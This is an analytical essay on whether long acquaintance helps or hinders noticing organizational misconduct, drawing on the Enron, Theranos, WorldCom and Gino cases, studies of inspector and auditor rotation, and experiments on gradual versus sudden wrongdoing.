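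Andersen's failure is harder to classify. The board's committee blamed the firm for not telling the board about its concerns over Enron's controls. C. E. Andrews, a managing partner at Andersen, replied in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* that the committee's report was "nothing more than a self-review" meant to shift blame. His criticism had some merit, because Herbert Winokur, one of the three signatories of the committee's *Report of Investigation* (2002), had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved Fastow's arrangements. But one of Andersen's own experts had objected, so the firm can hardly claim that it noticed nothing. Sixteen years of acquaintance may have made the explanations easier to believe, and fees of $52 million a year gave Andersen a strong incentive not to test them.

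### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its machines could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood. The machines handled only about a dozen kinds of test, often unreliably, and the company's laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' equipment.

Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who helped expose the fraud at Theranos, had barely started their careers when they joined the company in the fall of 2013. Both had left by the following spring. They saw the machines fail quality checks and colleagues throw out inconvenient results. When Shultz wrote to Holmes about it, her deputy, Ramesh Balwani, replied that Shultz did not understand the science, and Shultz resigned. Both later talked to John Carreyrou, a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, and Cheung also wrote to federal regulators. Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of fraud in 2022.

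Tyler Shultz had also gone to his grandfather George, a former US secretary of state who sat on the Theranos board. George believed Holmes, though he had known her for about three years and his grandson for more than twenty, so length of acquaintance alone doesn't explain whom he trusted. Holmes had convinced him that the technology worked, and he lacked the training to check.

Some of the company's longer-serving employees had doubts too. Ian Gibbons, a biochemist who joined in 2005, told his wife that the technology did not work, according to Carreyrou's *Bad Blood* (2018). So the newcomers may not have seen more than their senior colleagues did, but unlike those colleagues, they left within months and talked to outsiders. That took courage, since the company's lawyers pursued them, but neither had spent years helping to build the product.

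### WorldCom

Cynthia Cooper caught the fraud at WorldCom, a telecommunications company in Mississippi. She was an established insider who had run the internal audit department since the 1990s. In May 2002 her team began auditing the company's capital spending, partly because a newspaper had reported a former employee's complaints.

WorldCom paid other phone companies large fees to use their lines. These fees were running costs, which should have reduced its profits at once. Since early 2001, accountants working for the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had been recording part of them as investments, whose cost a company can spread over many years. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the audit. She carried on, and her team did some of the work at night so that nobody would notice. When she asked the controller, David Myers, for documents to support the entries, he admitted there were none. In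 June WorldCom announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion, a figure that later rose to about $11 billion.

Cooper's experience clearly helped. Her team knew the accounting systems and whom to ask, and she had the standing to take the matter to the board's audit committee over Sullivan's head. But she had no long acquaintance with these accounts. Her department mostly reviewed how efficiently the company ran and left the financial statements to the outside auditor, again Arthur Andersen. Watkins was in a similar position at Enron, with eight years in the company but two months in the division. Both women knew their organization well and had never approved the transactions, so they had no earlier judgments to defend. That may be a better position than a veteran's or a newcomer's, though two cases are not much evidence for it.

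### Max Bazerman and Francesca Gino

Max Bazerman, a professor at Harvard Business School, has written books about why people fail to notice wrongdoing and how they become complicit in it. In 2012 he and four co-authors reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign at the top instead of the bottom. One co-author was Francesca Gino, whom he had mentored since she was a doctoral student. GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reports that he attended her wedding and that their families once considered buying condos together. The two had also published an experiment on how people overlook misconduct that grows gradually. Later researchers failed to replicate it.

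In 2021 the three behavioral scientists who write the blog Data Colada presented evidence that the data behind two of the paper's experiments were fraudulent. Gino was responsible for one set of data. Another co-author, Dan Ariely of Duke University, obtained the other from an insurance company. The journal retracted the paper. Harvard investigated for two years and concluded that Gino was responsible for fraud. In May 2025 it revoked her tenure, the first time it had done so to a professor. Gino denies wrongdoing and has sued Harvard and the bloggers. Ariely also denies wrongdoing, according to Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas.

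Bazerman raised concerns about the insurance data with his co-authors but did not pursue them because he trusted Gino. His book *Inside an Academic Scandal* (2025) examines what he did and failed to do, and the role of relationships and trust in research fraud. People in his position rarely publish such accounts, and he had the expertise to recognize the pattern in himself.

His other remarks make the friendship look less decisive. He told GBH that if he had failed to oversee his colleagues' data, "I'm probably guilty of that on a hundred other papers as well". Most senior researchers in his field worked the same way. If that is right, he would also have trusted a co-author he had met the year before, and the norms of the profession explain his trust better than his long acquaintance with Gino does. He also took part in several attempts to repeat the finding, and when they failed he argued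 for retraction. By then his friendship with Gino had cooled, so it is hard to say how he would have reacted if they had still been close.

### How corruption becomes normal

The management scholars Blake Ashforth and Vikas Anand offered a general account of such cases in 2003. They wanted to explain how people who are honest elsewhere can join many others in their organization in corruption without much distress. "In most instances, the behavior creeps up on people," Anand said in the University of Arkansas' *Business As Usual*. He and Ashforth identified three processes that reinforce one another.

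In the process called institutionalization, a corrupt decision becomes routine. Aizawa (2019) explains in *Why Corruptions Become Normalized?* that the corruption starts with the leadership and then becomes embedded in the way the organization works. After a while staff carry it out like any other procedure, without anyone having to decide on it again.

Ashforth and Anand list eight rationalizations that people use to excuse misconduct. Suh, Sweeney and colleagues (2020) note in *Boiling the Frog Slowly* that five of them go back to a 1957 study of juvenile delinquents. The right-hand column below gives an imagined example of how each might sound to the clerk who pays the finance director's odd invoices.

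| Rationalization | What the clerk might tell herself |
|---|---|
| Denial of responsibility | He approved it, so it isn't my decision. |
| Denial of injury | A company this size won't miss the money. |
| Denial of victim | The shareholders have exploited him for years. |
| Social weighting | Other firms do far worse. |
| Appeal to higher loyalties | I can't let the team down. |
| Legality | No law actually forbids it. |
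| Metaphor of the ledger | After all he has done for us, he has earned it. |
| Refocusing attention | I'd rather think about closing the month's accounts. |

Socialization draws new staff into misconduct. Managers may reward newcomers for going along, or start them on small departures and work up to larger ones. Sometimes a newcomer gets out of a difficulty by making a reasonable-looking compromise that commits her to the next one. *Business as usual*, a 2004 article that Anand and Ashforth wrote with Mahendra Joshi, points out that newcomers learn the excuses along with the practices. Jenkins and Delbridge studied a company where employees accepted lying as a normal part of the job. Deception had been central to the business since its founding, so nobody there could remember a more honest period.

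In Vaughan's account of the shuttle, by contrast, the engineers thought they were following the rules. People who need an excuse still know, at some level, that there is something to excuse, so their baseline has not fully shifted. Long acquaintance strengthens the ledger excuse most, because a newcomer does not yet know of anything the director has done for the company. Anyone can use the other seven from the first week, which is a reason to doubt that tenure matters as much as the culture of the office.

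### Executives who slid into fraud

Suh and colleagues interviewed people convicted in major accounting frauds to learn how this feels to those involved. They found contact details for 104 former senior executives, nearly all from finance, and 13 agreed to interviews, which lasted 110 to 195 minutes. The first interviewee was so uncomfortable with the word "fraud" that the researchers replaced it with "crossing the line".

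Most of the 13 described a series of small steps. Some could not say when they had first crossed the line, and three still denied crossing it. The researchers sorted the accounts into five types. Some executives had followed what colleagues seemed to consider proper, some had gone along with requests, and some had identified strongly with an inner group. Some had acted deliberately for what they saw as the company's good, and some had slipped into false reporting while trying to repair a chaotic accounting system.

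A chief accounting officer whom the researchers call Joe took over a process for building up reserves and releasing them when the company needed to meet its profit forecast. He thought of it as "aggressive accounting, creative accounting", almost the same words that Enron's lawyers used. The process began before he arrived, the people involved had won praise for it, and the auditors had let it pass. It also reminded him of his earlier career at an audit firm, where he had seen partners help clients find adjustments that would cancel each other out. Joe was new to the process, but he brought lax standards from his old profession, so the company gained nothing from having a newcomer look at it.

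Kristina Linke, one of the researchers, said in the University of Groningen's *The slippery slope of corporate misconduct* that money had not motivated the executives. That is hard to accept on their word alone. Courts ordered nine of the 13 to pay money back, two of them at least $10 million each. The executives were explaining their own crimes years later, and a story about gradual drift makes them look better than one about greed. The small group who agreed to talk may also be those with the most sympathetic stories. Still, two of them eventually blew the whistle on the frauds they had joined, so taking part did not permanently stop them from seeing what was wrong.

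### Who exposes fraud

Larger sets of cases give a better idea of how often insiders speak up. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case to work out who first exposed it. They then set aside the cases that companies' own governance had revealed, which left 152.

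Employees exposed 17% of these frauds, more than any other group. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13% each, outside auditors about 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, only 7%. Access to inside information raised a person's chance of exposing a fraud by 15 percentage points. The researchers looked for whoever started the process, so they credit the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal, not Watkins, with exposing Enron.

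*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), also covers smaller crimes. ACFE members supplied details of 2,402 cases they had investigated. Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so they exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. If we add the cases that internal auditors and managers found in the course of their work, insiders account for about half.

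These figures rule out the idea that insiders are generally blind to fraud. They do not show that insiders are especially good at noticing it, because a company's employees far outnumber its auditors and have many more chances to see it. The figures also omit length of service, which matters most here. Both studies sort the people who exposed frauds by role, so a clerk with 20 years in the office and one with three weeks both count as "employee".

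The ACFE reports that fraudsters in their first year with an employer caused a median loss of $50,000, compared with $200,000 for those with more than ten years. Colleagues may check a trusted veteran less carefully, but veterans also tend to hold senior posts with access to more money. The median loss was $475,000 when the fraudster was an owner or executive and $50,000 when the fraudster was an ordinary employee. Until someone compares people in similar jobs, the pattern is weak evidence that trust leads to larger losses.

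The examiners also found that 84% of fraudsters had shown at least one behavioral warning sign, such as refusing to take vacations or being unusually close to a supplier. This is weaker evidence against their coworkers than it may seem, because the examiners recorded the signs after they knew who was guilty, and many honest people also skip their vacations.

### Silence, fear and the frauds nobody hears about

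A colleague who says nothing about misconduct may still have noticed it. Betty Vinson, an accountant at WorldCom, knew that the entries her bosses wanted were wrong. She planned to resign, but she was her family's main earner, and she stayed and made the entries. Anyone judging only by her conduct might have thought she had stopped noticing that they were wrong.

Dyck and colleagues provide some evidence that such silence is common. In health care, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of the money that the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds. In other industries they exposed 14%. It is unlikely that hospital staff are three times as observant as everyone else. More probably, many employees elsewhere also knew and kept quiet, and they had reason to, since 82% of the whistleblowers whose names became public said that they had lost their jobs or had their duties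 significantly changed. Outside auditors' share also rose, from 6% to 24%, after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, when a new standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. Their familiarity with clients is unlikely to have changed much in so short a time, so duties and incentives probably explain a good part of what looked like blindness before. (Whether auditors see less the longer they stay with a client is a separate question, with its own body of research.)

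Case histories can also mislead because they cover only frauds that became public. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not observe frauds that no one ever caught, or those that someone stopped before the public heard of them. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that long-serving staff spot 80 of every 100 frauds within weeks and their companies deal with them quietly. The other 20 grow into scandals, all involving experienced people who missed the signs or explained them away. A reader of case histories would conclude that veterans are bad at detecting fraud, even though they caught four out of five. Case histories also leave out the many times when a veteran accepted an innocent explanation for an odd invoice and was right.

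## Inspectors and auditors who return to the same organization

Inspection agencies record every visit, including the ones that find nothing, whereas case histories start from a scandal and work backward. Over the years, agencies usually send several inspectors to the same site, so researchers can compare a returning inspector with a new one at the same plant or restaurant. The choice of inspector often depends on who lives nearby or who has just retired. This makes the comparison close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances sort people into groups roughly as an experimenter would.

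### Medical device plants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects the plants that make medical devices every two years. Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, matched 4,767 inspections from 2000 to 2006 with 2,863 recalls of devices from the same plants. They examined whether the recall hazard, the chance that a plant will have a recall at a given time, depended on how often the investigator had visited the plant before.

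The hazard of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, regardless of what the investigator had found. According to Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), a good result from a first-time investigator predicted a 31% lower risk of a recall than a bad one. By the second visit, the result no longer predicted recalls, so a clean report from a returning investigator had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

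Recalls avoid the ambiguity of the violation counts that earlier researchers used, because recalls depend much less on the investigator's judgment. They are still an imperfect measure, since a company that looks hard for faults may recall more products than a careless one.

Ball and colleagues test several other explanations in their online appendix. Neither earlier recalls nor earlier inspection results predicted which plants got a returning investigator, which is evidence against the idea that the FDA sends the same investigator back to troublesome plants. Returning investigators were also about as likely as newcomers to give the worst of the FDA's three grades, which calls for official action. This suggests that they were not simply more lenient with people they knew. It also means that the agency could not have detected a problem by counting each investigator's serious findings.

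In about three quarters of the 1,570 repeat visits, the investigator had also made the previous inspection. Each of these consecutive visits was associated with a recall hazard about 22% higher. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the hazard did not rise, and was about 40% lower by the appendix's estimate. That estimate comes from only 423 visits, but it suggests that knowing the plant does no harm by itself.

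Siemsen argues that familiarity lets the plant relax its standards. A manager who expects the same investigator next time has a good idea of what she will check, unlike one who has just seen two different investigators. If so, part of the damage comes from the plant's knowledge of the investigator and can occur even if she is as observant as before.

INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that the researchers also simulated a policy of never sending an FDA investigator back to the same plant. In the simulation, there were about 100 fewer recalls a year, a fall of 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. At $8,000 per recall avoided, that would be a bargain, but the simulation assumes that repeat visits cause the extra recalls, and the third-visit figure rests on only 171 inspections. A milder rule would let investigators return but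 never twice in a row. Ball told Medical Xpress that full rotation had the larger benefit, but the results on back-to-back visits suggest that the milder rule might do nearly as well, and the FDA would keep more of its knowledge of each plant.

### Florida restaurants

In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2014) studied 426,831 inspections of about 61,000 Florida restaurants. The inspectors arrive unannounced and check 55 items. On average, the same inspector visits a restaurant three or four times before another takes over.

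Inspectors new to a restaurant reported an average of 9.4 violations, 27% more than the 7.4 reported by returning inspectors. The count rises when a new inspector arrives, drops on her second visit, and then hardly changes until the next new inspector. That inspector finds about as many violations as the previous one did on her first visit, so fixes alone don't explain the drop.

Jin and Lee used staff turnover to rule out the possibility that the state might have been sending new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. When inspectors in a district retire or new ones join, restaurants there get a new inspector for reasons unrelated to their cleanliness. The gap remained when they relied on these changes alone.

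They considered two main explanations. The first is that inspectors have different priorities, and restaurants learn them. If an inspector cares about clean bathrooms and not much about food temperature, the staff will focus on the bathrooms, and a new inspector who checks food temperature may find problems. The second is that an inspector's attention narrows. She checks everywhere on her first visit, but when she returns she goes to the places where she found problems last time.

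After adjusting for each inspector's strictness and tastes, Jin and Lee found that a newcomer reported 13% to 18% more violations than her predecessor would have on a second visit. They attribute this difference to attention, which would account for roughly half to two thirds of the raw gap. Nobody watched the inspectors at work, so "attention" here means whatever remained after the researchers had accounted for everything they could measure. Restaurants' catering to an inspector's tastes had a much smaller effect. When a newcomer was 65% stricter than her predecessor, she found only 1.9% more critical violations as a result of the restaurant having prepared for the wrong person.

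Paying less attention on a return visit can be reasonable. An inspector with several kitchens to see in a day may do well to start where she found problems last time. Jin and Lee leave open whether she is using her time efficiently or is biased toward confirming her earlier report. Either way, she will probably miss a new problem in a spot that was clean before.

They also argue against regulatory capture, in which inspectors come to serve the businesses they inspect, as an explanation. Only 1.6% of inspections lead to a fine, the average fine is $861, and a separate office sets it, so a restaurant has little to gain by corrupting an inspector. A restaurant that tried would do better to start on the inspector's first visit. This is a good argument against bribery but a weaker one against friendliness, because an inspector might overlook a few violations for a cook she likes without receiving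 anything in return.

If friendliness were the cause, the gap between newcomers and returning inspectors should keep widening as the visits add up. In the raw data for critical violations, the most serious kind, it widens at first and then stops:

| Visits by the previous inspector | Violations found when she returns | Violations found by a newcomer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1.49 | 1.96 | 32% |
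| 4 to 6 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 49% |
| 7 to 9 | 1.48 | 2.25 | 52% |
| 10 or more | 1.49 | 2.20 | 48% |

Most of this growth disappears when Jin and Lee compare each restaurant with itself and adjust for the date and the inspector. A new inspector then reports 0.28 more critical violations than a predecessor who has been there once before, and each further visit by the predecessor adds only 0.015 to the difference. An inspector's count falls by 0.29 between her first and second visits and by 0.013 between her second and third, so nearly all the change comes from having seen the restaurant once. This looks like an effect of familiarity, since two visits about six months apart are too few to build much loyalty and the drop is too sudden to come from a standard that drifts over years.

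Newness to the job also seems to matter. Inspectors who had done 30 or fewer inspections reported 18% to 27% more violations than others did. The differences between individual inspectors are larger than either effect. In one simulation, Jin and Lee assigned inspectors at random within each district, so that more than 80% of visits were first visits, and detected violations rose by 11% to 18%. Making every inspector as strict as the strictest one raised detected violations by at least 12 times as much. The study counts violations, not illnesses, so it doesn't show whether either change would make food safer.

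### Factories that supply global brands

Many international brands hire private auditors to check whether their suppliers obey rules on matters such as child labor, working hours and fire safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed 16,795 of these audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. When at least one member of the team had audited the factory before, the team reported 4% fewer violations on average (6.2 instead of 6.5). The comparison accounts for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

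Teams with more years of auditing experience reported more violations, though each extra year added less, whereas experience with the particular factory slightly reduced reporting. In Florida, novices reported the most. The results may differ because factory auditors have to learn how suppliers hide things. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that experience teaches auditors the "tricks of the trade", such as how to detect child labor when no children are present on the day of the audit.

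The number of violations that audit teams reported depended more on who paid for the audit than on whether auditors had been to the factory before. Teams reported 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

### Financial auditors and the rules on rotation

Payment is a larger problem in financial auditing, and relationships can last much longer. A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside firm checks them and states whether they are fair. The company pays the firm and can keep it for many years, as Enron kept Arthur Andersen. Regulators have tried to limit these relationships by making companies change the partner who leads the audit or the whole firm.

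Since 1978, the United States has required audit firms to rotate the partners who audit a company, at first every seven years. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to five years. As Lennox (2014) explains in *Auditor tenure and rotation*, the rule covers both the lead partner and the partner who reviews the lead's work. The firm itself can stay indefinitely. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, asked for comments on requiring companies to change audit firms. Most of the 684 letters it received opposed the idea, and in 2013 the House of Representatives passed a bill to prohibit such a requirement.

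The European Union went further with rules that took effect in June 2016. According to Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, they require listed companies, banks and insurers to change audit firms at least every 10 years and partners at least every seven. The European Commission had worried that a new partner was unlikely to criticize the work of a colleague at the same firm. Other governments have dropped mandatory firm rotation. South Korea, for example, required it from 2006 to 2010, then went back to rotating only partners.

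Both sides of the debate over auditor rotation mostly repeat the rival hypotheses about the veteran clerk, but each adds a point about incentives. Supporters expect the outgoing auditor to work harder in her last year because a successor will review her work. Opponents argue that auditors who know they must leave have less reason to learn the client's business.

### Moral seduction

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues make an influential argument for changing audit firms. They argue that most auditors who approve bad accounts never decide to be corrupt. Pressures accumulate slowly while the auditors go on believing that their judgment is sound, a process the researchers call moral seduction.

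Moore and colleagues describe how an auditor might come to take part in a client's misconduct over four years. In the first year, she accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. The next year, the client goes slightly past the edge, and she accepts that too because objecting would cast doubt on her earlier decision. In the third year, she approves a clear violation to avoid admitting two years of mistakes, and she hopes the client will put things right before the next audit. By the fourth year, she and the client are hiding what they have done.

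Several features of the job make the first step easy. An auditor who objects immediately upsets people she works with and may lose the client, whereas a scandal is a distant possibility. Her work also consists largely of approving or rejecting what the client proposes, rather than preparing the accounts herself. In laboratory studies, people approved a biased proposal from someone else more readily than they made one of their own.

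In this account, loyalty and normalization reinforce each other. The wish to keep the client affects the first decision, and the wish to be consistent makes that decision the baseline for the next. The theory also explains why Moore and colleagues dislike the American rule, since a new partner at the same firm still has the firm's earlier opinions to defend, which a partner from a different firm would not.

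Their evidence comes mostly from experiments on how self-interest distorts judgment in other settings, and they present the year-by-year escalation as a hypothesis. If this escalation were common, audits should get worse the longer an auditor works for the same organization.

### Whether audits get worse with time

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the PCAOB's own data to study American audits of a large group of public companies from 2008 to 2014. They found no evidence that audit quality declined, on average, over a partner's time with a client, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. After a change of partner, the audit took more hours and earned lower fees, but both changes reversed as the new partner settled in. We would expect this if new partners have a lot to learn.

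The study has two limitations. Partners could serve for at most five years, so it can't show what happens after that. Audit firms also replace some partners before their term ends. *Determinants and Career Consequences of Early Audit Partner Rotations*, by the same researchers, examined 3,973 changes of partner and found that early changes were often associated with serious problems, such as a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The partners who last five years are therefore probably better than average, which could hide a decline in their work over time.

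Research on whole audit firms has the same problem, but worse. Suppose half of an audit firm's new clients are careful companies that misstate their accounts in 2% of years, and the other half are reckless ones that do so in 10% of years. If all the reckless ones leave within a few years, the misstatement rate among the firm's clients will fall from 6% to 2%, even though its auditors have learned nothing. Risky clients do leave in practice, because auditors drop them and because companies with something to hide look for a more accommodating auditor. *Selection bias in audit firm tenure research* (Zhou, Weber and Wen, 2024) shows that this kind of bias affects the usual method, which compares long relationships with short ones instead of following each relationship over time.

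To try to account for clients' choices, Cheynel and Zhou (2024), in *Auditor Tenure and Misreporting*, built a model in which companies decide whether to misstate their accounts and whether to keep their auditor. Both the companies and the audit firms think ahead. Cheynel and Zhou estimate that auditors who have been with a client longer can do better work at lower cost. Clients in the model know this and misstate less. When they simulated a rule that forced American companies to change audit firms, misstatements increased. No one can check that prediction directly because the United States has never had such a rule.

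A different measure, how long misstatements lasted, gives the opposite result. CPA Practice Advisor (2018) reports that the accounting researchers Singer and Zhang found misstatements lasted about 2% longer for each additional year a company had kept the same audit firm. They lasted 18% longer after 10 years with the same firm than after one, with no further increase after that.

These findings may be compatible. An auditor who knows a company well could deter its managers from most misstatements but still be slow to find one she has already approved, like the clerk who stores "queried, fine" and never looks at the invoice again. If so, rotating auditors would expose some old errors but let more new ones through in the newcomer's first years.

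Florio's review covers 128 studies from 2000 to 2022. Up to 2015, the studies were about evenly split for and against compulsory rotation. Since then, slightly more have favored it, at least in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. Findings vary with the kind of rotation, the research method and the local rules, so the shift may reflect changes in where and how researchers do the studies. Counting studies for and against also gives a small survey the same weight as a study of every listed company. But if long tenure had a large effect on the average audit in either direction, two decades of research would probably have produced a clearer result.

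### When a newcomer is too trusting

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey's *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* describes an experiment that avoids the problem of clients choosing their auditors. Anonymous pairs of people played a game over a computer network. One played a manager, who chose between conservative and aggressive reporting and could make true or false claims about that choice. The other played an auditor, who chose between a cheap check and an expensive one. The cheap check was the better choice for the auditor if the manager had reported conservatively, and the worse choice if the manager had reported aggressively. The manager did best by reporting aggressively when the auditor chose the cheap check.

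The experimenters had some auditors keep the same manager and others rotate. They also varied whether auditors assessed how likely a manager's claims were to be true or the risk that they were false. When auditors assessed how likely the claims were to be true, those who stayed with one manager became too trusting, and rotation helped. When they assessed the risk that the claims were false, those who stayed were suitably skeptical, and those who rotated trusted too much.

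Bowlin and colleagues attribute this to confidence. An auditor who knows the manager can easily think of reasons to believe whichever possibility she is considering. She recalls times he was honest if asked whether he is honest, and things that looked odd if asked whether he is lying. A newcomer has less to draw on in both cases.

The participants were strangers playing an abstract game, with no career or friendship at stake. The experiment therefore tests how repeated dealings affect judgment, but it can't show whether a different question would help an auditor who would rather not find anything. Still, it suggests an easy alternative to rotation. Before replacing the ten-year clerk, her employer could try asking her what she would expect a fake invoice to look like.

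### Why inspectors and auditors differ

The inspectors' results mostly favor a fresh observer, while the auditors' results are mixed, probably in part because a large company's accounts are hard to understand. A new restaurant inspector can work through 55 items competently on her first visit, so acquaintance adds little, but a new auditor of a multinational bank may need a year or more to learn which transactions are normal. The FDA results fit this explanation less well, because device plants are complicated too, and first-time investigators still did best there. Checking for the same things at every plant may have helped them. The sample findings in Ball and colleagues' appendix mostly concern procedures that federal rules require of every plant.

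Audit clients pay their auditors, while the state pays restaurant inspectors. This should make auditors more lenient, so it doesn't explain why long-serving auditors look better than long-serving inspectors. But it may explain why replacing auditors achieves so little, because a new auditor wants to keep the client just as much as her predecessor did, while a new inspector has no reason to please the restaurant.

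Auditors also work in teams. A Florida inspector usually judges a kitchen alone, so a new inspector sees it entirely fresh. When an audit partner leaves, most of her team stays, and audit firms often have the new partner shadow the old one before taking over, so the new partner is only partly fresh, having already absorbed some of the team's habits. Teamwork also limits the damage a complacent partner can do, because a second partner reviews the work. The factory audits fit this pattern, since the 4% effect there comes from teams in which sometimes only one member had visited the site before.

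Finally, the researchers measured different things. Jin and Lee count violations, so an inspector who stops looking lowers the count at once. A missed defect can also show up in recalls, because patients and doctors can discover it whatever the investigator thought of the plant. Misstatements enter the statistics only if someone discovers them, and the person best placed to do so is often the auditor. An auditor who overlooks a fraud for 20 years therefore appears to have missed nothing, provided that nobody else finds it.

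## Experiments on gradual change and repeated exposure

Researchers who plant misconduct in an experiment know what an observer missed, which nobody can know about a real audit. They can also show two groups the same final act and vary only what each group saw before it. If normalization works as the shuttle's history suggests, people should object less to an act when the conduct before it worsened slowly, because each step becomes the baseline for the next. The best-known test of this prediction used jars of pennies.

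### The penny jars

In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked 76 people, mostly students, to check estimates of the money in photographed jars. Each jar held about $10. To approve an estimate, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10% of the truth. One group saw accurate estimates for ten rounds, then a jump to $14 in round 11. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in the same round. From then on, both groups saw the same estimates, all about 40% too high.

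The payments were meant to resemble an auditor's incentives. Participants earned 4% of each estimate they approved, so inflated figures paid better, but a computer checked one approval in ten and deducted $5 if the estimate was too far off. Someone who knowingly approved a $14 estimate that was too far off would therefore earn 56 cents and lose an average of 50 cents in fines, for a net gain of only 6 cents.

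Over the last six rounds, participants reportedly approved 52% of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 24% after a sudden jump. The paper reports the same pattern in three more experiments. In one, 65 people earned a dollar for each correct judgment, which gave them an incentive to reject inflated figures. They approved 19% after a gradual rise and 3% after a sudden jump. In another, participants switched to making their own estimates after 12 rounds. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed an average of $11.14, compared with $10.23 in the other group.

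Even if these numbers are accurate, they may have little to do with tolerating misconduct. Someone who has seen ten rising estimates that nobody contradicted has received bad information about what $10 in pennies looks like. The clerk with the odd invoice, however, can see that the purchase order is missing.

### The failed replication

Bazerman later took part in repeating one of the four experiments with the original procedure, and the replication did not confirm the result. He announced this in February 2025 on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators account for the data behind their joint papers. He wrote that he had "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stood by them. According to the same entry, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data.

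He did not say in his statement which experiment the team repeated or how many people took part. A small replication can miss a real effect, but the effect reported in 2009 was large. If the true effect were as large as the one reported in the first experiment, a repeat with only 76 people would detect it about 96% of the time.

The Atlantic reports that Harvard found Gino had committed misconduct in four papers, which she denies. The penny-jar paper was not one of them. The reasons to set it aside are the failed replication and the missing data, and neither requires assuming fraud.

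Without this paper, the claims that observers overlook misconduct because it grows slowly, and that they do so without realizing it, lose their main direct test. Gino and Bazerman based the second claim on how fast people decided and which words came to their minds afterward. The theory of moral seduction, which Bazerman helped to develop, is also weaker, because the year-by-year escalation it describes is still plausible but is again only a hypothesis.

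The NASA evidence and the inspection records do not depend on the penny-jar experiments. Older research on visual perception, which Gino and Bazerman cite, also found that people often miss gradual changes in front of them, although noticing that a picture has changed is a very different task from noticing that an invoice is improper.

### Auditors who read about a small violation

*Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose and colleagues, 2020) later tested the idea on people who check accounts for a living. It used a scenario about a company under pressure to misreport its earnings. In some versions, a minor rule violation that did not harm investors came first. The finance chief was either kind to employees and relaxed about earnings or set a harsher tone. Two of the researchers, Ikseon Suh and Kristina Linke, had interviewed the convicted executives who described sliding into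 fraud.

Executives who read the scenario were willing to misreport for the kind chief, whether or not a small violation had come first. Auditors then judged executives' decisions under the same conditions. The earlier violation did not affect their judgments either, but they saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief was harsh. If those executives were typical, the auditors underestimated the risk of fraud under kind chiefs.

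This is modest evidence against the slippery slope, because professional auditors did not behave as the penny-jar results would suggest. But one small violation in a written scenario only weakly resembles years of drift, and a study can easily find no effect because its participants barely noticed what the researchers had changed.

### Small steps and sudden leaps in people's own conduct

Other researchers have asked whether people are more likely to commit worse acts themselves if they start with small ones. In four experiments on bribery, Köbis, van Prooijen and colleagues found that they were less likely to (*The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, 2017).

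The Association for Psychological Science's *When a ‘Golden Opportunity’ to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up* describes the first experiment. In it, 86 students played the head of a construction company. Each had $50,000 to bid against a rival for a contract worth $120,000, and a public official gave it to the higher bidder. A computer played the rival and the official. Some players could take the official on a private vacation, which secured an advantage in all later rounds. Others had to start with a banquet, which brought an advantage in only a quarter of later rounds, and could add the vacation afterward. The banquet and vacation together cost the same as the vacation alone did for the first group.

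Players were much more likely to pay for the vacation when they could offer it right away. Vice quotes the paper's figure that the odds of severe bribery were 4.82 times higher on the abrupt route. At that ratio, if half the players on the abrupt route paid the severe bribe, about 17% would do so on the gradual one. The result held when players could win real money and when humans filled all the roles.

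The players knew they were doing wrong, since they rated severe bribery as less moral than mild bribery. Köbis suggests that people may find one large act easier to justify to themselves than a series of smaller ones. The gradual route also gave players with doubts a second chance to stop.

In 2015, Welsh and colleagues reported the reverse for cheating: people were more likely to cheat when the temptation grew gradually. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (Reeck, 2025) cites their work as evidence that gradual change encourages moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their own standards don't apply. The two results may be compatible, because a banquet for an official is recognizably a bribe from the start, while a slightly generous test score can pass for an honest mistake. Köbis's players also made their decisions in quick succession, which left little time for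 a new habit to form.

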